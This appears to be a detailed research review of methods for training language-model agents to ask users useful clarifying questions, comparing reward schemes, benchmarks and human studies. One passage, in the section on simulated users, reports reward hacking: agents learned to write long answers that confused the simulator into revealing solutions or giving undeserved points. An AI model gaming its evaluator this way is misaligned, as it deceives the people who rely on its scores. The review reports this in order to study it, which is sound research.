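| TravelGym | Find out a traveller's preferences and make the bookings (UserBench's tasks) | Training | 471 |
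| TauGym | Handle a shop or airline customer's request with tools | Training | 165 |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden mathematical rule by trying numbers | Training | 78 |
| TurtleGym | Discover the true story behind a puzzling summary | Training | 48 |
| PersuadeGym | Argue the user out of an opinion | Training | 42 |
| SearchGym | Answer general questions by searching the web | Held out | 125 |
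| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | Held out | 41 |
| IntentionGym | Ask about the details missing from a vague request | Held out | 40 |

Only TravelGym, IntentionGym and, to some extent, TauGym involve finding out what the user wants. In FunctionGym, the "user" is a fixed program that applies the rule to the numbers the agent sends. SearchGym hardly has a user, since the agent just searches and submits an answer. PersuadeGym rewards the agent for changing the user's mind, which is nearly the opposite of eliciting a preference.

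IntentionGym is the best test of whether elicitation carries over, but its scoring differs a lot from TravelGym's. Each task is a vague request with a list of missing details, labeled in the researchers' data as high, medium or low importance. The agent earns 1.0, 0.7 or 0.4 for asking about a detail, depending on its importance, minus 0.2 for each additional detail the same question covers. These rewards add up over the conversation, so a score can be well above 1.

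One language-model call generates the user's reply without access to the list, and a separate call identifies which details the question addressed. The agent never has to act on the answers, so a high score shows that it asks about the right things, but not whether it would use the answers to produce a better result.

### From rewards to learning

Qian and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models first learned to imitate about 1,000 high-scoring conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user. One training run could need about 4 million replies from the simulated user, so the researchers chose a model they could run themselves. In the final tests, GPT-4o played the user.

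The learning algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like M R and colleagues' training, it compares a group of conversations about the same task, in this case eight. Let *R*ᵢ be the trajectory score of conversation *i*, μ the average score in the group, and σ the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The credit for conversation *i*, called its advantage, is

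*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ.

Suppose two of the eight conversations score 1 and the others score 0. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the two successful conversations get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. Dividing by σ puts the advantages on the same scale whether a task's scores are widely or narrowly spread.

The algorithm then changes the model to raise the average, over every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote, of

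min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*).

Here *A* is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that held the conversation. If *A* is positive, making the token more likely increases this quantity. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, so the increase stops once ρ reaches 1 + ε. If *A* is negative, making the token less likely increases the quantity until ρ falls to 1 − ε. This keeps the model from changing too much in response to a few conversations.

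In GRPO, a group in which every conversation gets the same score provides no learning signal, because every *R*ᵢ equals μ. Kong and colleagues found that 38% to 42% of groups in the UserRL environments had identical scores early in training, depending on the model.

The UserRL environments reward individual turns in addition to the single score per conversation described so far. In TravelGym, a correct search and a question that uncovers a preference each earn 0.2, while a booking earns 1.0, 0.8 or 0 as before. The researchers therefore had to choose how to divide credit among the turns and how to combine the turn rewards into a trajectory score.

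The simplest way to divide credit is to give each turn its own reward. Qian and colleagues found that this quickly made training collapse, because so many turns earn nothing. In TelepathyGym, only a correct guess earns a reward. Suppose an agent asks whether the thing is alive, whether it is a mammal and whether it lives in the sea, then correctly guesses a whale. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The three questions made the guess possible, but each looks worthless by itself, as in Boutilier's ring of outcomes. Training this way therefore gives the agent no incentive to keep asking them.

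Discounted reward-to-go solves this by crediting each turn with what comes after it. If *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t*, the credit for that turn is

*c*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ was 0.8, so a reward counts for 20% less with each turn before it arrives. The three questions and the guess now get 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The researchers also tried giving every turn in a conversation the same credit. Another formula they tried maps rewards between 0 and 1 to values between 0.5 and 1, so that every turn gets some credit.

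The trajectory score can likewise be a plain sum of the turn rewards or a discounted one, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, which favours conversations that succeed early. The choice matters because TravelGym rewards the agent for uncovering preferences whether or not it uses them. For example, one agent might ask four good questions about a hotel, search, and then book the wrong one, for a total of 5 × 0.2 + 0 = 1.0. Another might ask nothing, search, and happen to book a suitable hotel, for 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. The plain sums are equal, although only the second user got a suitable hotel. With γ = 0.8, the discounted scores are 0.67 and 0.84.

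Discounting has its own drawback. A question that uncovers nothing reduces the value of all later rewards by 20%, which pushes the agent to hurry even if a real user would have been happy to answer.

In the experiments, how the whole conversation was scored mattered more than how credit was divided among turns. With equal credit for every turn, the 8B model averaged 0.565 across the eight environments when trained on the discounted score and 0.508 when trained on the plain sum. The other two ways of dividing credit gave 0.554 and 0.534 with the discounted score. The 4B model also did best with equal credit and the discounted score.

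Qian and colleagues' printed formula for combining the two kinds of reward is puzzling. It subtracts the group's average trajectory score from the turn's credit, so if every turn had the same credit, all eight conversations would have the same advantage and training could not favour the better ones. The equal-credit version presumably follows the standard formula for *A*ᵢ above, since the paper describes this version as mirroring the original GRPO.

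### Large gains in practised tasks, small ones elsewhere

The table gives the results for the most successful training method, with GPT-4o playing the user wherever a language model does.

| Environment | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained | 8B, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 0.141 | 0.509 | 0.573 | 0.364 |
| TauGym | 0.036 | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| FunctionGym | 0.077 | 0.333 | 0.423 | 0.282 |
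| TurtleGym | 0.085 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.292 |
| PersuadeGym | 0.405 | 0.464 | 0.532 | 0.377 |
| SearchGym (held out) | 0.856 | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.880 |
| TelepathyGym (held out) | 0.488 | 0.610 | 0.561 | 0.854 |
| IntentionGym (held out) | 1.740 | 1.808 | 1.818 | 1.898 |

The gain in TravelGym is large. Qian and colleagues give no score for the untrained 8B model, but Wang and Jiang (2026) report 0.158 in *PRIME*, using Qwen3-32B as the user. They also tried an alternative that takes less compute than training, in which the agent keeps written notes on what worked in earlier conversations and looks them up when they seem relevant. This raised the 8B model's score only to 0.215, compared with 0.573 with reinforcement learning.

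TravelGym also accounts for about four fifths of the trained 8B model's overall lead over GPT-4o. The 8B model averages 0.565 and GPT-4o averages 0.445, but these averages count every test task equally, and nearly half of the tasks are TravelGym trips. The 8B model had also practised these tasks, while GPT-4o had not. TravelGym's training and test trips draw on the same pool of preferences and follow the same rules about when the user reveals one, so the trained model could learn which topics tend to come up and how specific a question has to be.

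The gains are much smaller in the held-out environments, which better show whether the agents learned a general skill. In IntentionGym, the 4B model's score rose from 1.74 to 1.81, while GPT-4o scored 1.90. Over the 40 test tasks, this gain amounts to 2.7 points, or roughly three important details. The other three training methods left the 4B model slightly or clearly worse at IntentionGym than before training. One version of the 8B model scored 1.903, slightly above GPT-4o, but it wasn't the version with the best overall results. In TelepathyGym, the 4B model's correct guesses rose from 20 to 25 out of 41, while GPT-4o made 35.

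Kong and colleagues repeated the UserRL training without the imitation stage and with GPT-4o-mini as the user. Their 4B model again improved much more in TravelGym (from 0.277 to 0.538) than in IntentionGym (from 1.660 to 1.732). This shows that imitating GPT-4o is not necessary for a large gain in TravelGym, although Qian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stalled early without it. The best evidence that the skill can carry over comes from Kong and colleagues' other model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose IntentionGym score rose from 1.254 to 1.826 without any practice there. It started much lower than the Qwen3 models, so it may have had more to learn about asking questions at all.

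The two groups report different effects of training on the conversations. Qian and colleagues found that the untrained 4B model earned its last reward after an average of 2.3 turns, compared with 3.4 for GPT-4o and 6.6 for the trained 8B model, so the trained model made better use of long conversations. Kong and colleagues found that agents trained by the UserRL method used fewer turns and wrote shorter messages as training went on, and often committed to an answer before they knew enough. These agents had no imitation stage, which may explain the difference, because they never saw examples of long, successful conversations.

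Testing with GPT-4o after training with Qwen3-32B gives some protection against simulator exploitation, because an agent that had only learned to exploit Qwen's wording would probably have done badly with GPT-4o. But in TravelGym both models follow the same instructions for sorting the agent's messages and releasing one preference at a time, so the test cannot detect an agent that has learned to exploit those rules. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) later retrained agents in these environments with a different simulated user and found that the choice of simulated user also affects what agents learn.

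### The test with people

Qian and colleagues also had people take the simulated user's place in TelepathyGym and TurtleGym. Five unpaid volunteers, all PhD students in computer science, divided the tasks among themselves. They had a particular thing in mind for the agent to guess in TelepathyGym, and knew the full story behind each puzzle in TurtleGym. Wang and Jiang reproduce one such puzzle, in which the narrator's sister disappears and turns up the following spring, and the agent has to work out that she was hidden in a snowman.

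The trained agents did better with the students as users than with GPT-4o. In TelepathyGym, the 4B model's success rate was 61% with GPT-4o and 78% with the students, and the 8B model's was 56% with GPT-4o and 78% with the students. In TurtleGym, the 4B model scored 0.184 with GPT-4o and 0.295 with the students.

This may be because the students gave the agent more help than the simulated user, which can only reply "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" to a question in these games. In the conversation logs, the students often treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints, although they had instructions not to give the answer away. One told the agent, "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far." Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that people naturally treat such agents as collaborators. Their hints also show that a simulated user can be less helpful than a real one.

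But the test can't show that training made the agents better at working with people. The students talked only to trained agents, so there are no scores for an untrained model or GPT-4o with the same people. Hints like these would probably have helped any agent. The students also graded the agents' answers, and in TurtleGym, where a partly correct story earns partial credit, some of the increase could come from more generous grading.

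Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary, and the tasks limit what it can show about eliciting preferences. Both were guessing games in which the student already knew the correct answer, so students did not have to work out what they wanted. They also lost nothing if the agent got it wrong. The researchers did not try TravelGym with people, although the trained agents had most clearly overtaken GPT-4o in that environment.

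## Training that puts a value or a price on each question

If an agent asks four questions before completing a task and only one of the answers matters, a reward for the final result still gives all four questions the same credit. Rewarding the agent for every question is worse, because it can then get more reward by asking more. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to fix these problems, either by penalizing questions that burden the user or by estimating how much each answer helped.

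### Charging for the user's effort

Sun and colleagues penalize an agent for the effort its questions demand of the user. Their training method, PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalization), runs in an environment called UserVille, which makes precise tasks vague. The tasks come from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. A language model rewrites each task with at most one key detail, which shortens the average bug report from 194 words to 11. During training, GPT-5-Nano plays the user, who sees the full version and answers from it.

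Each simulated user also has one of 20 settings for how it likes to be asked questions. One user wants all the questions in a single message, one answers only multiple-choice questions, and one wants no questions at all. Eight of the settings appear only in the tests, including one for a user who wants a joke in every question.

The reward for a conversation is the task score plus an effort term and a preference term. To compute the effort term, the simulated user sorts the agent's questions by how hard they are to answer:

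- A question is low-effort if the full version of the task contains the answer. If all the questions are like this, the agent earns a bonus of 0.05.
- A question is medium-effort if the full version doesn't contain the answer and the user can only say "I don't know". Each one costs 0.1.
- A question is high-effort if the user would have to do some work to answer it, such as reading code. Each one costs 0.5.

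The preference term adds 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference and subtracts a penalty if it doesn't. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on the task, respects the preference, and asks one low-effort and one medium-effort question. Its reward is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75. Without the medium-effort question, the same task score would give a reward of 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90, so asking that question increases the reward only if it raises the task score by more than 0.15.

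Without these penalties, the agent asked too many questions. In a preliminary experiment, it asked an average of 4.65, about half of them good. Adding the penalties cut the average to 0.81, with 90% good. Adding the bonuses as well raised it to 1.10, with 93% good, so the penalties alone may have made the agent a little too reluctant to ask.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, and scored it on task success, effort and preferences for both sets of tasks. The average of these six scores rose from 45.3 to 62.0, while GPT-5 averaged 40.4. The two scores for task success rose from 38.6 to 56.3 on finding the code to change and from 18.2 to 26.6 on the research questions. GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 22.5 on these, so the trained agent's large overall lead comes mostly from how it asks questions.

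The training data included the precise version of each task as well as the vague ones. After training, the agent asked at least one question on 100% of the vague coding tasks, up from 50%, and on 85% of the vague research tasks, up from 51%. It still rarely asked when the prompt was precise. The coding agent was trained only to find the relevant functions, but its success rate on 100 full repair tasks with vague prompts also rose, from 29% to about 36%. With precise prompts, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

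### Why a flat price can fail

A simpler scheme deducts a fixed amount from the reward every time the agent involves the user. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tried this in UserRL's guessing games, training agents to maximise *R* − *wU*, where *R* is the task reward, *U* is the number of times the agent involves the user, and *w* is the amount deducted each time. Raising *w* reduced the burden on the user but could hurt task performance, because the agents explored less. Yao and colleagues think the reward was too sparse to teach the agents a better way of working.

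Their own method, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), first trains the agent to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o keeps a list of hypotheses, revises it when an answer contradicts one, and plans how to use the remaining turns. It then uses reinforcement learning with two small penalties. The agent loses 0.002 when it involves the user twice in a row. If it fails after using only *T*′ of its *T* turns, it also loses 0.01 × (*T* − *T*′) / *T*′ on every turn. An agent that fails after 5 of 15 turns therefore loses 0.02 per turn, which encourages it to keep gathering information.

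"Involving the user" here means only submitting an answer for the user to check. In TelepathyGym, where the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, a question such as whether the thing is alive counts as exploring the environment and isn't penalized. BAO therefore discourages repeated guessing, but it doesn't teach the agent to ask the user fewer questions.

Training with BAO reduces guessing. With GPT-4o as the user in TelepathyGym, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with UserRL spent 43% of its turns submitting answers, compared with 19% for one trained with BAO. Both eventually guessed correctly in 66% of games. In FunctionGym, where a fixed program stands in for the user, BAO also raised the success rate, from 53% to 69%.

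### Crediting a question for what the answer changed

The other approach is to work out what each user reply contributed. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) do this with CIGAsk, a method based on counterfactual information gain, which measures how much less likely the correct final answer would have been without the reply.

One of their examples comes from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The user means 2019, so the correct answer is 73,260. The agent asks which period the user has in mind, and the user says December 31, 2019. The gain from this turn is

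IG = ln *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln *P*(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

*P* comes from a frozen copy of the model, which stays the same while the agent learns. Li and colleagues don't report the probabilities for this example, so suppose the frozen copy gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. The gain is then ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The method limits gains to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies them by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. Li and colleagues also tried a model that was only prompted to clarify. It asked for "more context", the user just repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028. If a reply like that leaves the probability at 0.2, the reward for the question is zero.

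Because of the logarithm, a reply that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04 earns the same 0.42, although the agent will almost certainly still get the answer wrong. In decision theory, the reply's value of information would be zero because it doesn't change the decision.

If an agent never asks questions, the gain also gives it no incentive to start. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus based on labels in the dataset. For an ambiguous request, the agent gets +0.3 for asking at least once and −0.3 for not asking. For a clear request, it gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly.

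Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with GPT-4o playing the user in both training and testing. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well the words matched the correct answer. After an initial stage of imitation, the model scored 0.581 and never asked anything. After CIGAsk training, it scored 0.795 and asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests. The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, since without it the model asked about only 17% of those requests. The information gain improved the questions. Without it, the model still asked about 76% of the ambiguous requests, but its score in conversations where it asked was 0.700 instead of 0.768.

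The agent also asked a question in response to 26% of the clear requests. Because only about one request in six is ambiguous, roughly 60% of the conversations in which it asked a question didn't need one. The same training on a different model, Gemma-2-9B, produced an agent that asked questions in response to 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. The reward can train an agent to avoid unnecessary questions, but how well it does so depends on the model.

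### Crediting a question for what the agent did next

CIGAsk needs to know the correct answer during training. InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, uses the agent's own next action instead. It takes the words the agent wrote after the user's reply and computes how likely they were with the reply, and how likely they would have been had the reply read "No information found." If the next action consists of *L* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_L, the credit for the question is

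*r* = (1/*L*) Σₖ [ln π(*y*ₖ | with the reply) − ln π(*y*ₖ | with the placeholder)],

where π is the probability that the agent gives each token, given the ones before it. Suppose the agent asks about travel dates, hears "the second week of March", and searches for flights that week. It would have been unlikely to search for those dates without the reply, so the question gets credit.

However, a misleading reply changes the agent's next action just as much as a helpful one, so InfoPO combines this credit with the task reward. The question credit gets the most weight when all the conversations in a group have the same task score, which leaves GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm behind UserRL, with no training signal. The weight is β / (1 + exp(σ/*T*)), where σ is the standard deviation of the task scores, β scales the weight, and *T* sets how fast it falls from its maximum of β/2 as σ grows.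 In the UserRL environments, β and *T* are both 0.5, so the weight is 0.25 when all the scores are equal and 0.13 when σ is 0.5.

Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of this credit to succeed. If the user has one of *M* equally likely goals and the agent is to identify it with probability 1 − δ, its total expected credit must be at least

ln *M* − *h*(δ) − δ ln(*M* − 1), where *h*(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

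For eight goals and 90% success, this comes to 2.08 − 0.33 − 0.19 = 1.56. The proof replaces the placeholder with an average over the replies the user might have given, so it applies only approximately to the training. The proof also doesn't show that an agent with enough credit will succeed. When Kong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the question credit alone, without the task reward, it averaged 0.312 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.455 for the full method and 0.267 before training.

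GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and the main tests. In TravelGym, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.589 when trained with InfoPO and 0.538 when trained with UserRL's method. In IntentionGym, which the agent had not practised, it scored 1.862 with InfoPO and 1.732 with UserRL's method. Of the tenth of turns that received the most credit, 59% were targeted questions and 12% were generic ones.

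InfoPO does not penalize agents for asking questions. In the UserRL environments, the agents' conversations at first grew longer while their messages grew shorter. In a customer-service benchmark, both conversations and messages grew shorter from the start. The agents were therefore not simply learning to talk more. But these tests don't compare requests that need a question with requests that don't, so they can't show whether the agents learned when not to ask.

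### Rewarding questions about known gaps

Researchers who remove details from a request know what is missing and can reward the agent for asking about it. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) removes details from exam questions to build a benchmark called AskBench. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain, and a checklist records what was removed. In a second set of tasks, the request is complete, but the user confidently states something false that the agent has to correct.

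On every turn before the last, the agent earns

- 1.0 for a question that covers the whole checklist;
- 0.8 for a question that covers part of it;
- −0.8 for a question that covers none of it;
- −2.0 for answering, even if the answer is correct.

On the last turn it earns 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for asking yet another question.

The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A larger Qwen3 model simulated the user, computed the rewards and graded the tests. On requests with missing details, training raised accuracy from 33% to 62%. The share of answers in which the whole checklist had been resolved rose from 21% to 68%.

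Some of the gain in accuracy may not come from asking questions. Average accuracy across the four source datasets also rose, from 56% to 74%, on the original exam questions, which had no information missing. The agent had apparently become better at answering exam questions in general, perhaps because much of its training material was medical and mathematical.

The reward encourages asking too much. Every training request had a gap or a false claim in it, so the agent never practised on one that it should answer without asking. The reward also depends on what the latest question covers, so, as written, the agent could be rewarded twice for asking the same thing. Zhao and colleagues tested for over-asking with IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for agents. The untrained model answered every clear instruction directly. The agent trained on missing details did so for 62.5%, and the agent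 trained on false claims for 50%. These figures are rough, because all the published rates for clear instructions are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight such instructions. But the same problem appeared in the larger test on false claims, where the agent trained for that task asked an unnecessary question in 46% of conversations.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, also removed details from complete requests, but started from real messages to a commercial assistant. They prepared the training conversations in advance. At each point in a conversation, a strong model that could see the missing details proposed several questions. A simulated user with the complete request answered them, and a program recorded which details each answer revealed. The program merged conversations that had uncovered the same details, producing a map of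 possible conversations instead of a long list.

Each question then gets a reward with two parts. The first is a fixed amount for each detail the question reveals, up to a cap. The second is the average of how well the final answers further along the map match what the user wanted, minus a penalty for each additional question.

Suppose a user asks for help choosing a laptop. Each detail the agent learns adds 0.1 to its reward, and each question it asks subtracts 0.05.

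| Question | Details revealed | Value of what follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's your budget, and what will you use it for?" | 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "Do you have a favourite colour?" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "Can you tell me more?" | 0 | 0.50, the average of the other two | 0.45 |

The last question gets the average value minus 0.05, because it wastes a turn and changes nothing. Training converts these rewards into advantages, as GRPO does. The agent then learns to imitate each question with weight exp(*A*/β), where *A* is the question's advantage. If β is 1, the weights are 4.1, 0.58 and 0.42, so the agent imitates the question about budget and use about seven times as strongly as the one about colour.

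This worked well on the researchers' own test. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions on 2% of vague requests. After training, it did so on 88% of requests with an unclear goal and 91% of those that also lacked details. It asked questions on only 5% of complete requests, compared with 43% for the original model when told to ask if needed. A simulated user with the same design as the one used in training answered the questions.

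Zhang and colleagues credit this restraint to the comparison between questions, which they argue discourages asking when every possible question is of little use. The formula doesn't seem to do this. If all the questions are equally useless, each has an advantage of zero and a weight of 1, so the agent still imitates them. The restraint more likely comes from the example conversations, because a model trained only to imitate the best of them asked questions on about 6% of complete requests, nearly as few as the agent trained with the comparison.

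As with AskBench, answers improved even when the request was complete and there was nothing to ask. The score for covering what the user wanted rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests and from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest ones, so better questions probably explain only part of the gain on vague requests. The habit of asking carried over only partly to unfamiliar material. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%.

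### Which agents learned when not to ask

The table shows how often each agent asked something before and after training.

| Method | User in the tests | Something missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | GPT-5-Nano, other models, and people | 50% → 100% (coding), 51% → 85% (research) | Low after training |
| CIGAsk | GPT-4o | 0% → 87% | 0% → 26% |
| InfoPO | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 | Not compared | Not compared |
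| BAO | GPT-4o, or a fixed program | Not compared | Not compared |
| AskBench training | Qwen3-30B | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% |
| *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* | A simulated user with the complete request | 2% → 88–91% | 2% → 5% |

The rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that an agent needs practice with requests it should just answer, which PPP and CIGAsk included in training and AskBench did not. Most of CIGAsk's training requests were clear, but its Qwen agent still asked questions about a quarter of the clear requests in the test, so practice alone isn't enough.

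"Nothing missing" is also easier to define in a benchmark than for real users' requests. In these benchmarks, it means that the researchers removed nothing from the request, or that a dataset's annotators thought the request was clear.

### What scores from simulated users can establish

Simulated users are useful for comparing rewards because researchers can keep the tasks and the user the same, remove one part of the reward, and see what changes. Li and colleagues did this with the bonus for asking.

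Agents in two studies scored similarly when different models played the user, so they had not merely learned the habits of one model. Sun and colleagues tested their coding agent with four other models as the user, and its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. When Kong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the user, the average score in the UserRL environments went from 0.552 to 0.558.

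Such a check can also catch agents that exploit the simulator. In TurtleGym, where the agent has to work out the story behind a puzzle, Yao and colleagues used the small Qwen3-8B model as both user and judge in training. Some agents learned to write long answers that confused it into revealing the solution or giving undeserved points. When GPT-4o replaced it in the test, the agent trained with UserRL's method kept only 15% of its training score, while the BAO agent kept 58%.

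But changing the model doesn't help with errors that all the simulators share. Sun and colleagues' simulated users all answered from a full description of the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user always cooperates, while real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate. They therefore expect their results to be an upper bound.

Of these groups, only Sun and colleagues report a test with people. They had 33 people with programming experience work through 100 SWE-Bench tasks with each of three agents: the PPP agent, the same model before PPP training, and GPT-5. The participants didn't know which agent they had. They could see the full description of the bug and the correct fix, much as the simulated user could see the full task.

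Participants gave the PPP agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained model and 85% for GPT-5. People seem to have preferred working with the PPP agent over the untrained model even though it was little better at fixing bugs.

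The penalty for effort transferred less well. In simulation the agent asked almost no high-effort questions, but with people it asked more of them than either of the other agents. Some participants complained that its questions were too general or too many, or that it kept asking for details they couldn't give. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to their simulator, which treats a question as easy if the answer is in the task description, even though a person has to find it there.

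## Experiments in which real people answered the questions

Sun and colleagues found in their test with people that users' opinion of an assistant can differ from how much it helps them. Most experiments with people mainly measure these opinions. One of the larger experiments tested *CollabLLM*, an assistant that Wu, Galley and colleagues at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech presented in 2025. They trained it to collaborate on writing, coding and mathematics.

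### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi let their simulated annotator see one more exchange before ranking a reply. CollabLLM takes this further and scores each reply by how the whole conversation is likely to turn out. Let *m* be the reply, *t* the conversation up to and including it, *f* the turns that follow, and *g* the user's goal. The multiturn-aware reward is

MR(*m*) = E[*R*(*t* + *f* | *g*)],

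where E means the average over the ways the conversation might continue, and *R* is the score for the conversation:

*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

Task success compares the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on the code. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write. A language-model judge rates engagement from 0 to 1.

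GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in future turns. It is given the goal, which for a writing task is a finished article, and told to act like a person who wants something similar. It is also told to start with vague demands, make occasional mistakes, mention preferences, and end the chat once it is satisfied or the assistant can't help further. For each candidate reply, the program simulates three continuations of up to two turns and averages their scores.

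In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes the code immediately and adds steps the user didn't ask for, such as deleting punctuation and common words. CollabLLM first asks about details such as which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. The code gets a higher rating from a judge that considers only the immediate helpfulness of each reply. Both replies score zero on task success at first, because the code is wrong and the questions contain no code. When the score includes the next two turns, the questions score much higher than the code.

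This example uses invented numbers, except that λ is 0.0005 for coding tasks. Suppose the three continuations after the questions use 1,000 tokens each, the judge rates engagement at 0.9, and the code passes its tests in two of them. Those two each score 1 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and the third scores 0 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, for an average of 1.07. Suppose also that after the immediate code, the user objects to the extra steps but the corrected function still fails every time. With 1,200 tokens and an engagement rating of 0.4, each of these continuations scores 0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2.

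Training makes the model more likely to ask the questions. But engagement accounts for 0.5 of the 1.27-point difference between the two replies, and the judge's instructions reserve the top rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The model therefore receives reward for asking questions, as well as for what the answers make possible.

### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the version of CollabLLM that learned from comparisons of its own replies during training.

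| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the reference article (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents (0–100) | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code (0–100) | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, mathematics (0–100) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

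The reported 18.5% gain in task performance is the average of three relative gains over the model told to ask questions: 5.1%, 18.2% and 32.0%. The absolute gains were 1.8 to 4 points, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and mathematics problems.

The reported 46.3% average gain in interactivity is meant to be relative to the better baseline, but for mathematics it was calculated from the untrained model's score of 44.0 instead of the prompted model's 46.0. Correcting this lowers the average gain to about 44%. A high interactivity score is also weak evidence that users benefit, because the training reward included a very similar rating.

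The tendency to ask for clarification partly transferred to new material. Wu and colleagues tested the model trained on coding with questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### CollabLLM with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $10 per conversation. They assigned each participant a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement to write. Participants chose a topic from a list, noted down some ideas, and then wrote the document with CollabLLM or one of the two baselines, without knowing which. They rated the interaction every three exchanges, and at the end they rated both the document and the whole interaction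 from 1 to 10.

Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the model prompted to ask questions. They also rated CollabLLM higher than the prompted model during the conversation. The comparison with the prompted model is better evidence for the training, because both assistants were meant to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", and someone also reported having to repeat information to CollabLLM.

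The reported 17.6% gain in satisfaction over the untrained model appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of participants rated their document "very good" (9–10) with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3% with the untrained model. The shares who rated it at least "good" were much closer, at 91.4% and 88.5%.

The study's rules suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they could not finish early even if the assistant produced a good draft after two. They were also instructed to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. This made them behave more like the simulated user, which starts with vague demands and reveals more later. People working on their own documents might paste in everything they have, ignore the questions or leave.

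The study also covered only short pieces of writing, so it can't show whether CollabLLM would help people with code or mathematics. Participants were paid to write on topics from a list, and nobody followed up to see whether they used the documents. Their notes recorded some of what they wanted before the assistant could influence them, but the researchers didn't report comparing the documents with these notes. The ratings therefore show that people liked the documents, but not how well the documents matched what they had first wanted.

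CollabLLM was trained with only one kind of simulated user, so the experiment also can't show how much the choice of simulator matters. A later study with 283 people examined that question.

### Whether people mind being asked

People who ask an AI about their own health seem to welcome its questions if they notice them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version of it that the researchers had prompted and trained to ask for context. Participants found the modified version more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which one they would choose for a future topic.

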